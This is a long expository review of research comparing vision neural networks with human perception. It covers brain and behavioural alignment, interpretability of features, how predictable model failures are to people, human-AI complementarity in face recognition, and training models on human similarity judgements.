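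It is clearer that networks' match to the brain stops improving as their accuracy rises than that it gets worse. The trend lines for the brain recordings follow the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, so they show how good a match can get, not how well a typical network does. Gokce and colleagues found only a levelling-off. Both results contradict the older hope that networks would keep becoming better models of the brain as they got better at recognizing objects.

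### What the maps leave out

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be very different from the effect of removing something. Suppose a network's score for "cat" is the strength of the ears plus the strength of the whiskers, capped at 1. If both are fully visible, the sum is 2 and the score is 1. Making either slightly fainter doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero for both, but erasing both would reduce the score to 0. A gradient-based map would therefore omit the only two features the network uses. There was a real mismatch of this sort in Zhang and colleagues' face-trained network, where the eyebrows mattered far more than the attribution maps suggested.

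Maps also work badly for features that have no specific location in the image. For example, the traces a camera leaves cover the whole photograph, so a map could not distinguish them from the objects they overlap.

Another objection is that gradient maps tend to be speckled, while people paint in smooth strokes, so the two would correlate poorly even if they highlighted the same regions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tests this by shrinking the maps by a factor of 16, which averages out the speckles. More accurate networks still matched people less well. This answers the objection well, but shrinking a map can't restore a feature that the gradient missed.

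A gradient measures how small changes to an image affect a network's output, and adversarial training teaches the network to resist such changes. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 may therefore have matched people best partly because its gradient maps were cleaner, and not only because it relied more on the features people use.

Fel and colleagues' strongest reply is an experiment that doesn't use gradients. They showed 199 people pictures that revealed, against a background of noise, between 1 and 100 per cent of the pixels that human players had chosen as most important. People had to decide quickly whether each picture contained an animal, and the networks classified the same pictures. The researchers compared how fast accuracy rose as more became visible. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy again tended to match people less well, and a standard vision transformer used the visible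 parts less efficiently than people did. This supports the claim that such networks depend on something people leave out. But pictures on a background of noise are unlike anything in a network's training, which could make its accuracy rise more slowly for reasons unrelated to the features it usually uses.

Some networks produce a different kind of map as they run, made of attention weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the next step. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four captioning models on the same data and compared their attention with the gaze of 49 people. The models differed only in the design of the parts that process the image and write the caption.

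When models wrote captions with an LSTM, an older design, their attention matched people's gaze 81 to 89 per cent as well as people's gaze matched each other's. With a transformer, the figure was 47 to 74 per cent. But the LSTM models' attention was spread widely, and it changed less than people's gaze did when the task switched from describing a scene to describing what someone in it was paying attention to. A model's attention can therefore match people's gaze well without reflecting the reasons people look where they do.

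### Splitting activity into features

Researchers can study a network's units to learn what it responds to in an image, and not only where. This is difficult because many units seem to respond to unrelated things. A well-known unit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

According to a common hypothesis called superposition, networks represent more features than they have units by using combinations of units, known as directions. Suppose a layer has two units, and grass activates the first, fur activates the second, and water activates both equally. If both units are equally active, the image might contain water or both grass and fur. A sparse autoencoder favors the explanation with the fewest features, which here is water.

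In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers. For each patch of an image, most of these networks produce 768 numbers. The autoencoder turns them into 7,680 numbers, keeps the 38 largest, sets the others to zero and uses the result to approximate the original 768. Training reduces the error in this approximation. Each of the 7,680 positions is a candidate feature, and the researchers can find out what it represents by collecting the images that activate it most.

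The activity rebuilt from the features accounted for 71 to 90 per cent of the variation in the original, so the features don't capture all of it. The features also depend partly on the tool. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on each network from a different random start, 84 per cent of one network's features reappeared, but only about half did for two others.

### Can people understand the features?

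In earlier experiments, people saw images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Colin and colleagues found that people could solve this task without understanding the unit. They replaced the strongly activating examples with almost uninformative ones, and people still chose correctly 60 per cent of the time for one network and 54 per cent for another, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

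The researchers designed two tasks without this shortcut. In both, participants studied a feature through a synthetic image, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heat maps showing where it was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, or wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

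A click scores 50 if the feature's activity at that spot equals its average over the image, and 100 if the activity is highest there. For example, if the average is higher than the activity at 70 per cent of the pixels, a click on a spot with higher activity than 85 per cent of the pixels scores 75, because 85 is halfway between 70 and 100. This makes small, concentrated features comparable with spread-out ones.

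| Network | Training | Pointing score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Object categories | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Object categories | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

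People understood the features of ViT-B best. The four general-purpose networks are the same size as ViT-B but scored lower on both tasks. DINOv2 had the lowest pointing score and the least agreement between descriptions, yet people felt most confident about its features. The differences in confidence were small, but they don't suggest that people can tell when they have misunderstood a feature.

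The choice of features may have favoured ViT-B and ViT-S. Colin and colleagues selected the three features that mattered most for classifying each of 559 ImageNet photographs, and these two networks had learned ImageNet's categories directly. DINOv2 might have done better with features that matter for other tasks, such as outlining objects.

Networks that performed better at classifying images, dividing them into regions or grouping the parts of an object were not significantly easier or harder to understand. Features were easier to understand in networks where they were active in small areas of the image, perhaps because a small area gives people something definite to look at, such as a beak. This correlation was 0.91 for the pointing task.

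A network's agreement with people's similarity judgements also correlated with its pointing score, but only for broad comparisons. On THINGS, the collection of photographs used for odd-one-out choices, the correlation was 0.84. For fine comparisons, such as how alike two species of butterfly look, the correlations were −0.41 on one dataset and 0.20 on another, and neither was significant.

Colin and colleagues suggest that people understand a feature more easily when it groups things as they would. A network that treats birds as one kind of thing is likely to have a feature that is active for birds in general, and people have a word for that. But a network can judge the similarity of two butterflies exactly as people do and still group butterflies with patterned curtains. The difference may also have a statistical cause. Earlier work found that many kinds of networks agree closely with people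 on fine comparisons, which leaves little variation between networks that could predict anything.

With only six networks, these correlations are fragile. The correlation for broad similarity fell to 0.71 on a second dataset, where it was not significant. The paper tests 27 correlations between the interpretability scores and other properties, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Locality and broad agreement may also be correlated across these six networks, in which case the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

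### Are single units readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders are most useful if single units are hard to understand, and some researchers now doubt that the units are. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* returns to InceptionV1, which its author, Cammarata, had helped to study years earlier. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the unit that responds to both cats and cars is responding to a V shape they share. Almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer originally made sense. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 per cent became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change to the network's size or training images.

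Most of the other evidence comes from language models. Cammarata's best-known figure, that about 90 per cent of units have one main function, comes from Qwen3-32B, with a unit's positive and negative activity counted separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study of language models, found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

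*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay's broader argument little more than a hunch, and Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. The essay's main example for vision is a redesigned version of an old convolutional classifier. Finding out whether the units of current vision transformers are as readable would require a test like Colin and colleagues', with people who don't know what answer to expect.

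### Naming a feature and using it

Daube and colleagues note that a network might recognise horses by a watermark that appears on many photographs of horses. A feature that responds to that watermark would do very well in Colin and colleagues' tasks, because people could point to the watermark and their descriptions of it would agree. But nobody uses a watermark to recognise a horse. People might also recognise a friend partly by the curve of a cheek, yet find that curve hard to name.

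The V shape is a less obvious case. People can easily name it and see it in a cat's face, but that doesn't establish that they rely on it to recognise cats. Colin and colleagues' results also suggest that understanding a feature and using it are separate. Features were not significantly easier to understand in networks that based their decisions on the same regions as people, with a correlation of just 0.14 for pointing.

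To test whether people and networks share a feature, researchers still have to change it in a picture and see whether the answers of both change. Computer-generated faces are convenient for this because the experimenter knows the exact shape and colouring of every face.

### Inside face networks

Colin and colleagues tested only general-purpose image networks. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* examines individual units in a face-recognition network. Some respond to several people whose faces lie close together in the network's representation, as do neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. The paper suggests that such units help a network get from visual features to the final layer, where a unit can represent one person seen from any angle.

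The paper concludes that the network and the brain share computational mechanisms. The similarity is real but, like a high RSA score, it is weak evidence of shared features. A unit that adds up weighted inputs will usually respond similarly to faces with similar inputs, whatever those inputs represent.

Other researchers look for directions in a network's representations that correspond to properties of a face. For example, subtracting the average representation of neutral faces from the average for smiling faces gives a direction for smiling. *Challenging the Classical View* uses networks to test the idea that recognising identity and recognising expression help each other. If the idea is right, a network trained only on identity should also come to represent expression, and the directions for expression should become more separate from those for identity in later layers. If the two sets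 of directions are at right angles, a face's representation can move along the smiling direction without getting closer to that of another person's face.

Daube and colleagues went further and tested whether people and networks use the same features to judge who a face resembles. Fourteen people each completed 1,800 trials. In each trial they saw six random computer-generated faces, chose the one most like a particular colleague, and rated the similarity from memory. The researchers then used five networks to predict each person's ratings. All five had the same basic design and had learned from about 3 million generated images, but their tasks differed:

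- One learned to place images of the same person close together.
- One learned to name 2,004 people.
- One learned to name them and also to report six other properties of each image.
- One, an autoencoder, learned to compress an image and rebuild it.
- One learned to draw the face from the front, whatever the angle of the original.

Daube and colleagues tested whether a network that successfully predicted a person's ratings relied on the same features as the person. They also predicted the ratings directly from the three-dimensional shape of each face, then measured how much information about the ratings the two predictions shared. The overlap is large if both predictions succeed on the same trials for the same reason.

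The network that drew faces from the front predicted people's ratings best, about as well as the true shape did, and the ordinary autoencoder was a close second. The three networks trained to identify people did clearly worse. The networks that predicted better also showed more overlap, which suggests that they did better because they had kept the shape information people were using. Adding the true shape to the autoencoders' activity did not improve the predictions. Skin texture did not predict the ratings, which is surprising given the evidence from photographic negatives that people rely on pigmentation.

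A much simpler method did almost as well as the autoencoders. It described each image by 512 common pixel patterns and was not trained on any task. Its predictions also overlapped with those based on shape. The faces did not vary in pose as they do in ordinary photographs, so shape and pixels were closely linked. To separate the two, Daube and colleagues also tested people and networks on faces at new angles and of different ages and sexes. They concluded that the network that drew faces from the front was the most similar to people overall.

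That conclusion is consistent with the earlier finding that face-trained networks are sensitive to critical features. A network that only has to separate 2,004 people can discard shape details it doesn't need, while someone comparing a stranger with a colleague may still use them.

The participants also differed from one another in consistent ways. When fitted to one person's ratings, the best networks predicted that person's ratings better than the other participants' ratings did. So even these four colleagues did not share a single set of features for a network to match.

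## Do mismatched features predict failures that people cannot foresee?

A network that recognises cows by the grass around them will miss a cow on a beach. People can predict that failure if they know the network relies on grass, but otherwise it will probably surprise them. A model that uses different features from people could therefore fail more often, fail in ways that are harder to predict, or both. Many studies test whether models that resemble people fail less, but few test whether people can predict the failures.

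### Resemblance and resistance to attack

An adversarial example fools a model but not a person, so we might expect models that resemble people to resist such images better. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 118 vision models, using the models' scores on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks. Neural benchmarks compare a model's activity with recordings from primate brains, behavioural ones compare its answers with people's, and engineering ones measure how well it copes with conditions such as low contrast or unfamiliar kinds of image. The researchers ran four standard attacks on every model at three strengths, the strongest of which could change each colour value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

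| Average score | Most variation in resistance it explained | Attacks with a significant relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13% | All three strengths |
| Behavioural | 7.1% | Weakest only |
| Engineering | 27% | Two weakest |

Some individual benchmarks were much better predictors than these averages. The best ones involved texture and shape, for example how well a model predicts the responses of early visual areas to natural textures, or how often it classifies an image by shape when shape and texture conflict. Many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with resistance to the stronger attacks, a pattern that is not visible in the averages.

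With 106 benchmarks and three attack strengths, some correlations would be high by chance. But chance is less likely to explain why texture and shape tests from separate research groups rank near the top. The link may still be indirect. Hoak and colleagues cite work by Subramanian and others arguing that the range of spatial frequencies a network uses explains both its shape bias and its resistance to attack. If that is right, one specific mismatch in features predicts this kind of failure, and an overall resemblance score is too coarse to detect it.

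### Why partial agreement can be worst

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths predicted a more surprising relationship. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it more like a horse than a dog?" The student interprets each answer using its own sense of which things are alike. If the two disagree about a share ε of such comparisons, each answer carries this many bits of useful information:

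1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

When the student and teacher disagree about 10 per cent of comparisons, each answer provides 0.53 bits of information, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as a perfectly matched student would. At 40 per cent it needs about 34 times as many, and at 50 per cent the answers are useless. Above 50 per cent they become useful again, because a student given the disagreement rate can reverse every answer. At 90 per cent it does as well as it would at 10 per cent.

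To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 networks with over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The networks that agreed most with people were best at learning new categories from a few examples, and those that agreed least did better than those in the middle. The groups ranked in the same order on three sets of difficult pictures. The table gives the percentage that each group of five networks classified correctly.

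| Pictures | Most aligned | Near average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs that fool most networks | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

These gaps are large, but each comes from comparing a handful of networks without controlling for their general accuracy. Across all 491 networks, after controlling for general accuracy, distance from average alignment explained about 20 per cent of the variation in learning from a single example and at most 6 per cent of the variation on the difficult pictures.

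The theory also fits the least aligned networks poorly. It predicts an advantage for them only if they reverse more than half of people's comparisons, which seems unlikely for networks that classify photographs well. A network whose similarities were unrelated to people's would match 50 per cent of those comparisons, where the theory predicts the worst results. The good results among the least aligned networks may instead come from particular designs. All the networks in the BEiT family, for example, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples.

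High representational alignment therefore seems to help, but low alignment is a poor reason to expect a model to fail often. Reznik and colleagues similarly recommend testing a model's robustness separately from its agreement with people. None of these experiments measured how people expected the models to behave.

### The surprise rate

Suppose a person looks at each image before the model does and forecasts whether the model will get it right. The surprise rate is the share of cases the person expected the model to get right that it got wrong:

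surprise rate = expected right but wrong ÷ all expected right

If someone expects a model to succeed on 800 images and it fails on 40 of them, the surprise rate is 5 per cent. To interpret that rate, we need the model's overall error rate, because the two will be equal if the person's forecasts are unrelated to the model's mistakes. We also need the number of failures the person forecast. Someone who expects failure almost everywhere will seldom be surprised, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to rely on the model.

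Researchers more often measure simulatability, which *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) defines as the share of trials on which a participant picks the same class as the model, whether or not the model is right. Participants therefore get credit for predicting the model's exact wrong answer. But a high score can come mostly from easy images, where the person and the model both name the right bird, even if the surprise rate on the other images is high.

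The simplest way to forecast a model's failures is to expect it to fail wherever you would. With this method, error consistency determines the surprise rate. In the earlier example, where a person and a model each got 90 per cent of the images right, the surprise rate would be 10 per cent at a kappa of 0 and 6 per cent at a kappa of 0.4.

People seem to expect a classifier to work the way human intelligence does, which *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (Mueller, 2020) calls cognitive anthropomorphism. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), participants expected an AI system to be right most of the time, and a mathematical model in which people project their own beliefs onto the system predicted participants' responses to its explanations well. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a study with strong experimental evidence that people expect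 AI to find the same problems difficult as humans do, and so conclude too much when it fails at problems that are easy for people or solves ones that are hard for them.

People are slow to change their beliefs about what an AI system can do. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimate AI agents relative to themselves and expect an agent that is good at one task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people carry their impression of a system from one task to another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) found that, when mistakes have serious consequences, mistaken expectations can make more capable language models do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to give them.

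### Guessing what a network will say

People can use strategies other than projection. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked participants to "think like a machine". In their first experiment, 200 people saw 48 meaningless patterns that AlexNet, an early image classifier, had confidently labelled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each pattern, they chose between AlexNet's label and another label from the set. They picked AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

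The experimenters then offered all 48 labels at once and reported that 88 per cent of participants agreed with the network more often than chance predicts. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this figure includes people who barely beat chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the network once on average, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. By this method, 45 per cent of participants would show agreement even if they all guessed. On average, participants chose the network's label for only 10 per cent of the images, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. None of the 335 people in two such experiments matched the network on half of the images.

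Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments. The network had labelled one pattern, a glowing orange curve, as a volcano. Some participants chose between "volcano" and three random labels, and others between "volcano" and three things that can have a similar orange curve: a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Over ten such images, agreement with the network fell from 49.8 per cent with random alternatives to 28.5 per cent with similar ones, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The experimenters also produced images on which people did no better than chance, whatever the alternatives.

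People can often identify a crude property that the network responded to, such as a colour or a curve, but they usually can't predict which object label it will give. A crude guess may still be enough to foresee that something will go wrong. The patterns were also an extreme test, because no ordinary camera would produce them.

*When will AI misclassify?* (2023) used unaltered photographs that many classifiers get wrong, the kind on which Sucholutsky and Griffiths found large differences between networks. For example, classifiers label a bird a "sundial" because of its shadow, and a straw beach umbrella a "broom". In five experiments, people with no special knowledge predicted which photographs machines would misclassify and what the wrong answer would be. They could do this even when the pictures appeared one at a time in a continuous stream. People can therefore foresee at least some failures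 on ordinary photographs, although they would make few of these mistakes themselves.

The errors in these photographs may be unusually easy for people to predict, because their cause is visible. A straw umbrella looks somewhat like a broom. If a network relied instead on the traces a camera leaves in an image, people would have nothing to notice. Some visible changes might also mislead them. *The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks* applied 17 alterations to pictures of tools. None substantially impaired people's recognition, but almost all harmed nearly every one of six popular classifiers, often catastrophically. Someone who judged the difficulty of those pictures by their own experience would have predicted few of these failures.

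Information about a model can help people foresee its errors. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) gave participants either attribution maps or example images to help them predict a classifier's answers. Both made errors easier to catch. The maps helped more, and the benefits were not additive when participants saw both. Even maps that omit some of what a network uses can evidently correct the assumption that it decides as a person would.

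### Easy for people, hard for current models

Vision-language models have made the old classifiers' errors rarer and added new ones. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) gives the example of a Gemini model that found a flashlight an older system had missed, but took a lamp on the wall for a gun. Three benchmarks from 2026 concentrate on tasks that people find easy:

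| Benchmark | What it asks | People | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | What a scene implies, such as whether a car would fit in a gap | 93.1% | 53.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ActiveVision | Tracing, counting and comparing shapes across an image | 96.1% | 10.6% (GPT-5.5) |
| HumanSightBench | Short questions about what is visible | Three people had to agree on the right answer | 65.6% within three tries (GPT-6 Astra) |

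*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 images and videos. Its results allow a rough estimate of how often a model would surprise someone who expects it to succeed wherever they would. If a person answers 93.1 per cent of the tasks correctly and GPT-6 Astra answers 53.6 per cent correctly, the model must fail on between 42 and 50 per cent of the tasks the person gets right, depending on how far their errors overlap.

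That estimate applies only to this benchmark and to people who judge by their own ability. Someone who has used these models a lot may already expect them to fail. The failures may also have causes other than mismatched features. Guo and colleagues attributed 53 per cent of them to perception, such as missing a decisive visual cue, and 41 per cent to inferring something the picture doesn't show, such as a motive. Missing a cue is closer to a difference in features than misreading a motive is.

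*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a test designed so that no short description of an image contains the answer. One task is to follow a rope through its crossings to the far end, which a person does by moving their eyes along it. Coding agents that could write and run image-processing programs scored between 24.7 and 50.6 per cent, and often didn't detect that a program had failed. The models may lack a procedure for looking again, even where the features they extract are adequate. The exact scores are uncertain because the study used only 85 items and three human participants, but the gap between people and models is far too large for that to matter.

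*HumanSightBench* is the least suitable for estimating how often models fail, because Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed questions that models had mastered, after first making sure that each of its 2,876 questions was clear and easy for people. The remaining questions show where models are weak. No model solved more than 27.5 per cent of the counting questions within three tries, while GPT-6 Astra solved 83.4 per cent of the questions that required distinguishing fine details.

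Such uneven ability is hard to guess from the outside. Models' errors differ from people's even on more formal tasks. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) gave an earlier generation of models six tests of reading charts, and on every test the match between the models' errors and people's fell far below the noise ceiling. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks put users off more than errors on hard tasks. It found that seeing more errors made people use a tool less, but its results suggest that errors unlike a person's can change beliefs about the tool without changing what people will pay to use it.

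### Errors that other models can predict

A failure that surprises people may still be predictable. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, trained a small classifier to predict when three commercial models would answer a question about a photograph wrongly. The classifier used the internal activity and uncertainty of a 4-billion-parameter model given the same photograph and question. It had no access to the commercial models' answers. Given one question that a commercial model would get wrong and one that it would get right, the classifier rated the first as riskier about 80 per cent of the time.

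The predictions were far better than guessing, but not good enough to rely on. At the setting that best balanced missed failures against false alarms, the method caught 61 to 76 per cent of the failures, but 59 to 75 per cent of its warnings were wrong. The predictions were possible partly because the models shared weaknesses. When two of them failed on the same question, another model used to label the errors gave both the same kind of reason 71 to 76 per cent of the time. Hou and colleagues used these shared weaknesses to train a small model that adds a hint to each question, pointing to the relevant part of the picture. The hints raised the three models' accuracy by 3.8 to 7.7 percentage points on the main test.

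Asking a model about its own weaknesses works much less well. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked 33 models how accurately they would answer various kinds of visual question, then tested them. The open models' predictions correctly identified which of two question types they were worse at only 52 per cent of the time, while the average accuracy of other models identified it 94 per cent of the time. When asked directly which of two types they would do better on, models were right 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

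A model can predict its average accuracy well and still be wrong about individual tasks. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average accuracy of 86 per cent and achieved 87, but the task for which it predicted the lowest accuracy, finding small details in large images, was one of its best. Of 27 open models, 22 predicted almost the same accuracy for counting 21 to 50 objects as for counting one to three. After training on their past accuracy, the models could predict their general level of accuracy but not their particular weaknesses.

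Once a model began answering, the probabilities it assigned to its answers gave some indication of where it was stronger or weaker than other models. Averaged over five questions of each type, they correlated at 0.26 with these differences, compared with 0.12 for the model's stated predictions. For now, looking up other models' results is a better way to find out where a model will fail than asking it.

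### An experiment on features and surprise

No published study directly relates the surprise rate to a mismatch in features. The experiments on forecasting didn't measure which features people and models were using, and the experiments on features didn't ask for forecasts. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, used part of the necessary design: participants saw labelled images, predicted whether a classifier would get each one right, and in some cases received extra information about it. A fuller experiment could go like this:

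1. Train several networks of the same design to recognise animals, varying how strongly the background indicates the animal, so that some networks rely on it more than others.
2. Swap animals and backgrounds in a set of photographs, and measure how much each swap changes the answers of people and of each network.
3. Choose new, unedited photographs on which all the networks have the same error rate. Some should have unusual backgrounds and others should have partly hidden animals, so that every network has something to fail on.
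4. Ask people to forecast each network's success on every photograph. Tell half of them which feature the network relies on.
5. Ask another group to forecast the answers of a person, as a baseline.

If mismatched features cause surprises, the surprise rate should rise with the mismatch even though the error rate doesn't. It should also be lower among participants who know about the background. If it rose equally whether or not participants knew, ignorance of the feature couldn't be the whole explanation. The human baseline matters because people can be hard to predict too. Kandul (2023) argues that AI would be more concerning if it were less predictable than a human operator and people misjudged the size of that gap.

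### Mistaken identity and hospital markings

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches. Face-recognition software had matched a poor image from a shop's security camera with his driving-licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the recording had then picked him out of a set of photographs. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Several other wrongful arrests in the United States have happened in a similar way.

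These cases are serious, but they are weak evidence that networks process faces in ways people can't anticipate. The software searches a large collection for the most similar faces, so its mistakes tend to be look-alikes. In Williams's case, a person accepted the software's mistake. Researchers also use face-recognition software to find look-alikes for hard tests of people. *Selecting police super-recognisers* used it to choose pictures of different people who resembled each other, partly because police officers often have to judge such pictures.

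Searching more photographs also produces more false matches. If face recognition software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, searching 10 million photographs will produce about ten false matches, however closely the software's features resemble those people use. An officer who has seen the software compare two photographs almost without error may not expect that many.

Official tests give a better idea of how often systems fail. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported on 189 face-recognition algorithms. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some demographic groups than for others, and the rates were particularly high for African and East Asian faces. Some algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs were partly responsible. People make a similar error,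 called the other-race effect, in that they are worse at recognizing faces of other races. Someone who knows the test results can foresee that errors will be more common for some groups, but not which searches will go wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues' review of shortcut learning describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal marker that staff placed in the picture, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. A radiologist, who looks at the lungs, would have had no reason to expect the network to fail when the marker changed. The cause of this failure is much better established than that of the arrests, because the researchers identified both the feature and the change that made it unreliable.

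Even so, such cases don't show how common the problem is. They become known when someone notices the error and traces it, so undetected errors are left out. Nobody counts the searches or X-rays that went well, either. The arrests also don't show how much the network's features contributed to the errors, compared with a bad photograph or careless police work. And they don't show whether eyewitnesses working without the software would have made fewer mistakes.

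### When different features help

If a person and a model fail on different cases, combining their judgements can remove errors that either would make alone. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, using pairs of photographs chosen because both people and algorithms found them hard. The participants included 57 forensic examiners, who had three months to judge how likely each pair was to show the same person.

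The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing scores 0.5. The median examiner scored 0.93 and the median student 0.68. They combined an examiner with an algorithm by putting both sets of ratings on the same scale and averaging them.

| Algorithm | Score alone | Combined with one examiner |
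|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.68 | No better than the examiner alone |
| 2016 | 0.76 | About as good as two examiners |
| First 2017 algorithm | 0.85 | About as good as two examiners |
| Second 2017 algorithm | 0.96 | Better than two examiners, with a median of 1.0 |

The best algorithm was more accurate than most examiners, so it isn't surprising that it helped. The 2016 algorithm is more informative because it was much less accurate than a typical examiner but helped about as much as a second examiner did. The most likely reason is that its errors overlapped less with the first examiner's. The result doesn't identify the features responsible, and the study "does not explain how the strategies are different", according to a NIST account republished by Neuroscience News as *Face Recognition Experts Perform Better with AI as Partners*.

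The same benefit appears with objects. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* collected decisions by people and networks on 4,800 images, many of them noisy, and found that the two made different types of errors even when about equally accurate. On some images that were easy for networks, at most one person in six was right. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports that such differences persist in networks that outperform people, and that a simple way of combining people and networks did better than either alone.

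Averaging a person's judgement with the model's works even if nobody can foresee which cases the model will get wrong, but the two judgements must be made separately. The examiners in Phillips and colleagues' study didn't know the algorithm's answers. An officer checking the results of a face search sees only people the software has already picked out as similar, so the officer's opinion adds less. The choice of officer could make this worse. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* found that super-recognisers, though highly accurate, decide quickly and confidently and lean towards answering "same person", while forensic examiners are slower and show no such bias.

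## Training models to see more as people do

Averaging a person's judgement with a model's doesn't reduce the mismatch between them. Developers can try to reduce it by training the model to be more like people, and each attempt also tests whether resemblance matters. The 491 networks that Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared differed in design, size and training images as well as in how well they matched people, so any of these differences could have affected their performance. In a training study, researchers make one model more human-like and measure what else changes. They still need a control, because extra training can improve a model for reasons other than its resemblance to people.

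### The broad categories that models miss

People group objects at several levels. A poodle belongs with other poodles, but also with other dogs and with other animals. According to *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, vision models capture the similarities among closely related things, such as breeds of dog, but relate broad categories much less systematically. One vision transformer represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. In another example, from Lampinen and Greff's *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025), most people shown a fox, a cat and a starfish pick the starfish as the odd one out. Most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on features such as background colour and texture.

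The obvious remedy is to train models on the human odd-one-out choices from THINGS. But those choices cover only 1,854 images. Models trained on them directly fitted those particular images too closely, and nearly always became worse at learning ImageNet categories from a single example. A method called AligNet avoids this by fitting one model to the human choices and using it to judge many more images:

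1. The researchers took SigLIP-So400m, a large vision-language model, and froze its weights. They then fitted a formula that turns each image's representation *x* into *Wx* + *b*, choosing *W* and *b* so that the new representations predicted how likely people were to make each choice. A penalty kept *W* close to a simple rescaling, to preserve the fine distinctions the model already made. This raised the model's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent, where the noise ceiling is 66.7. The adjusted model became the teacher.
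2. They sorted ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs into 500 clusters according to the teacher's representations. From these they drew 10 million sets of three, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher assigned a probability to each possible odd one out.
3. They trained other models, the students, to give the same probabilities. Another penalty kept each student's weights close to their starting values.

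The third step minimises the sum of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*) over the three possible answers, where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives the starfish 0.7, the cat 0.2 and the fox 0.1. A student that gives each one third has an error of 0.30, and one that matches the teacher exactly has an error of 0. Students therefore learn how uncertain each choice is as well as which answer is most likely.

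### What the human judgements added

The researchers tested the students on Levels, a new dataset of odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Some sets of three images came from three different categories, and others came from a single category. As a control, the researchers also trained students with a teacher not fitted to human choices. The table, based on results in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, gives the percentage of sets on which each student agreed with most people.

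| Student | Different categories: before / control / AligNet | Same category: before / control / AligNet |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (trained on object categories) | 36 / 56 / 68 | 46 / 57 / 60 |
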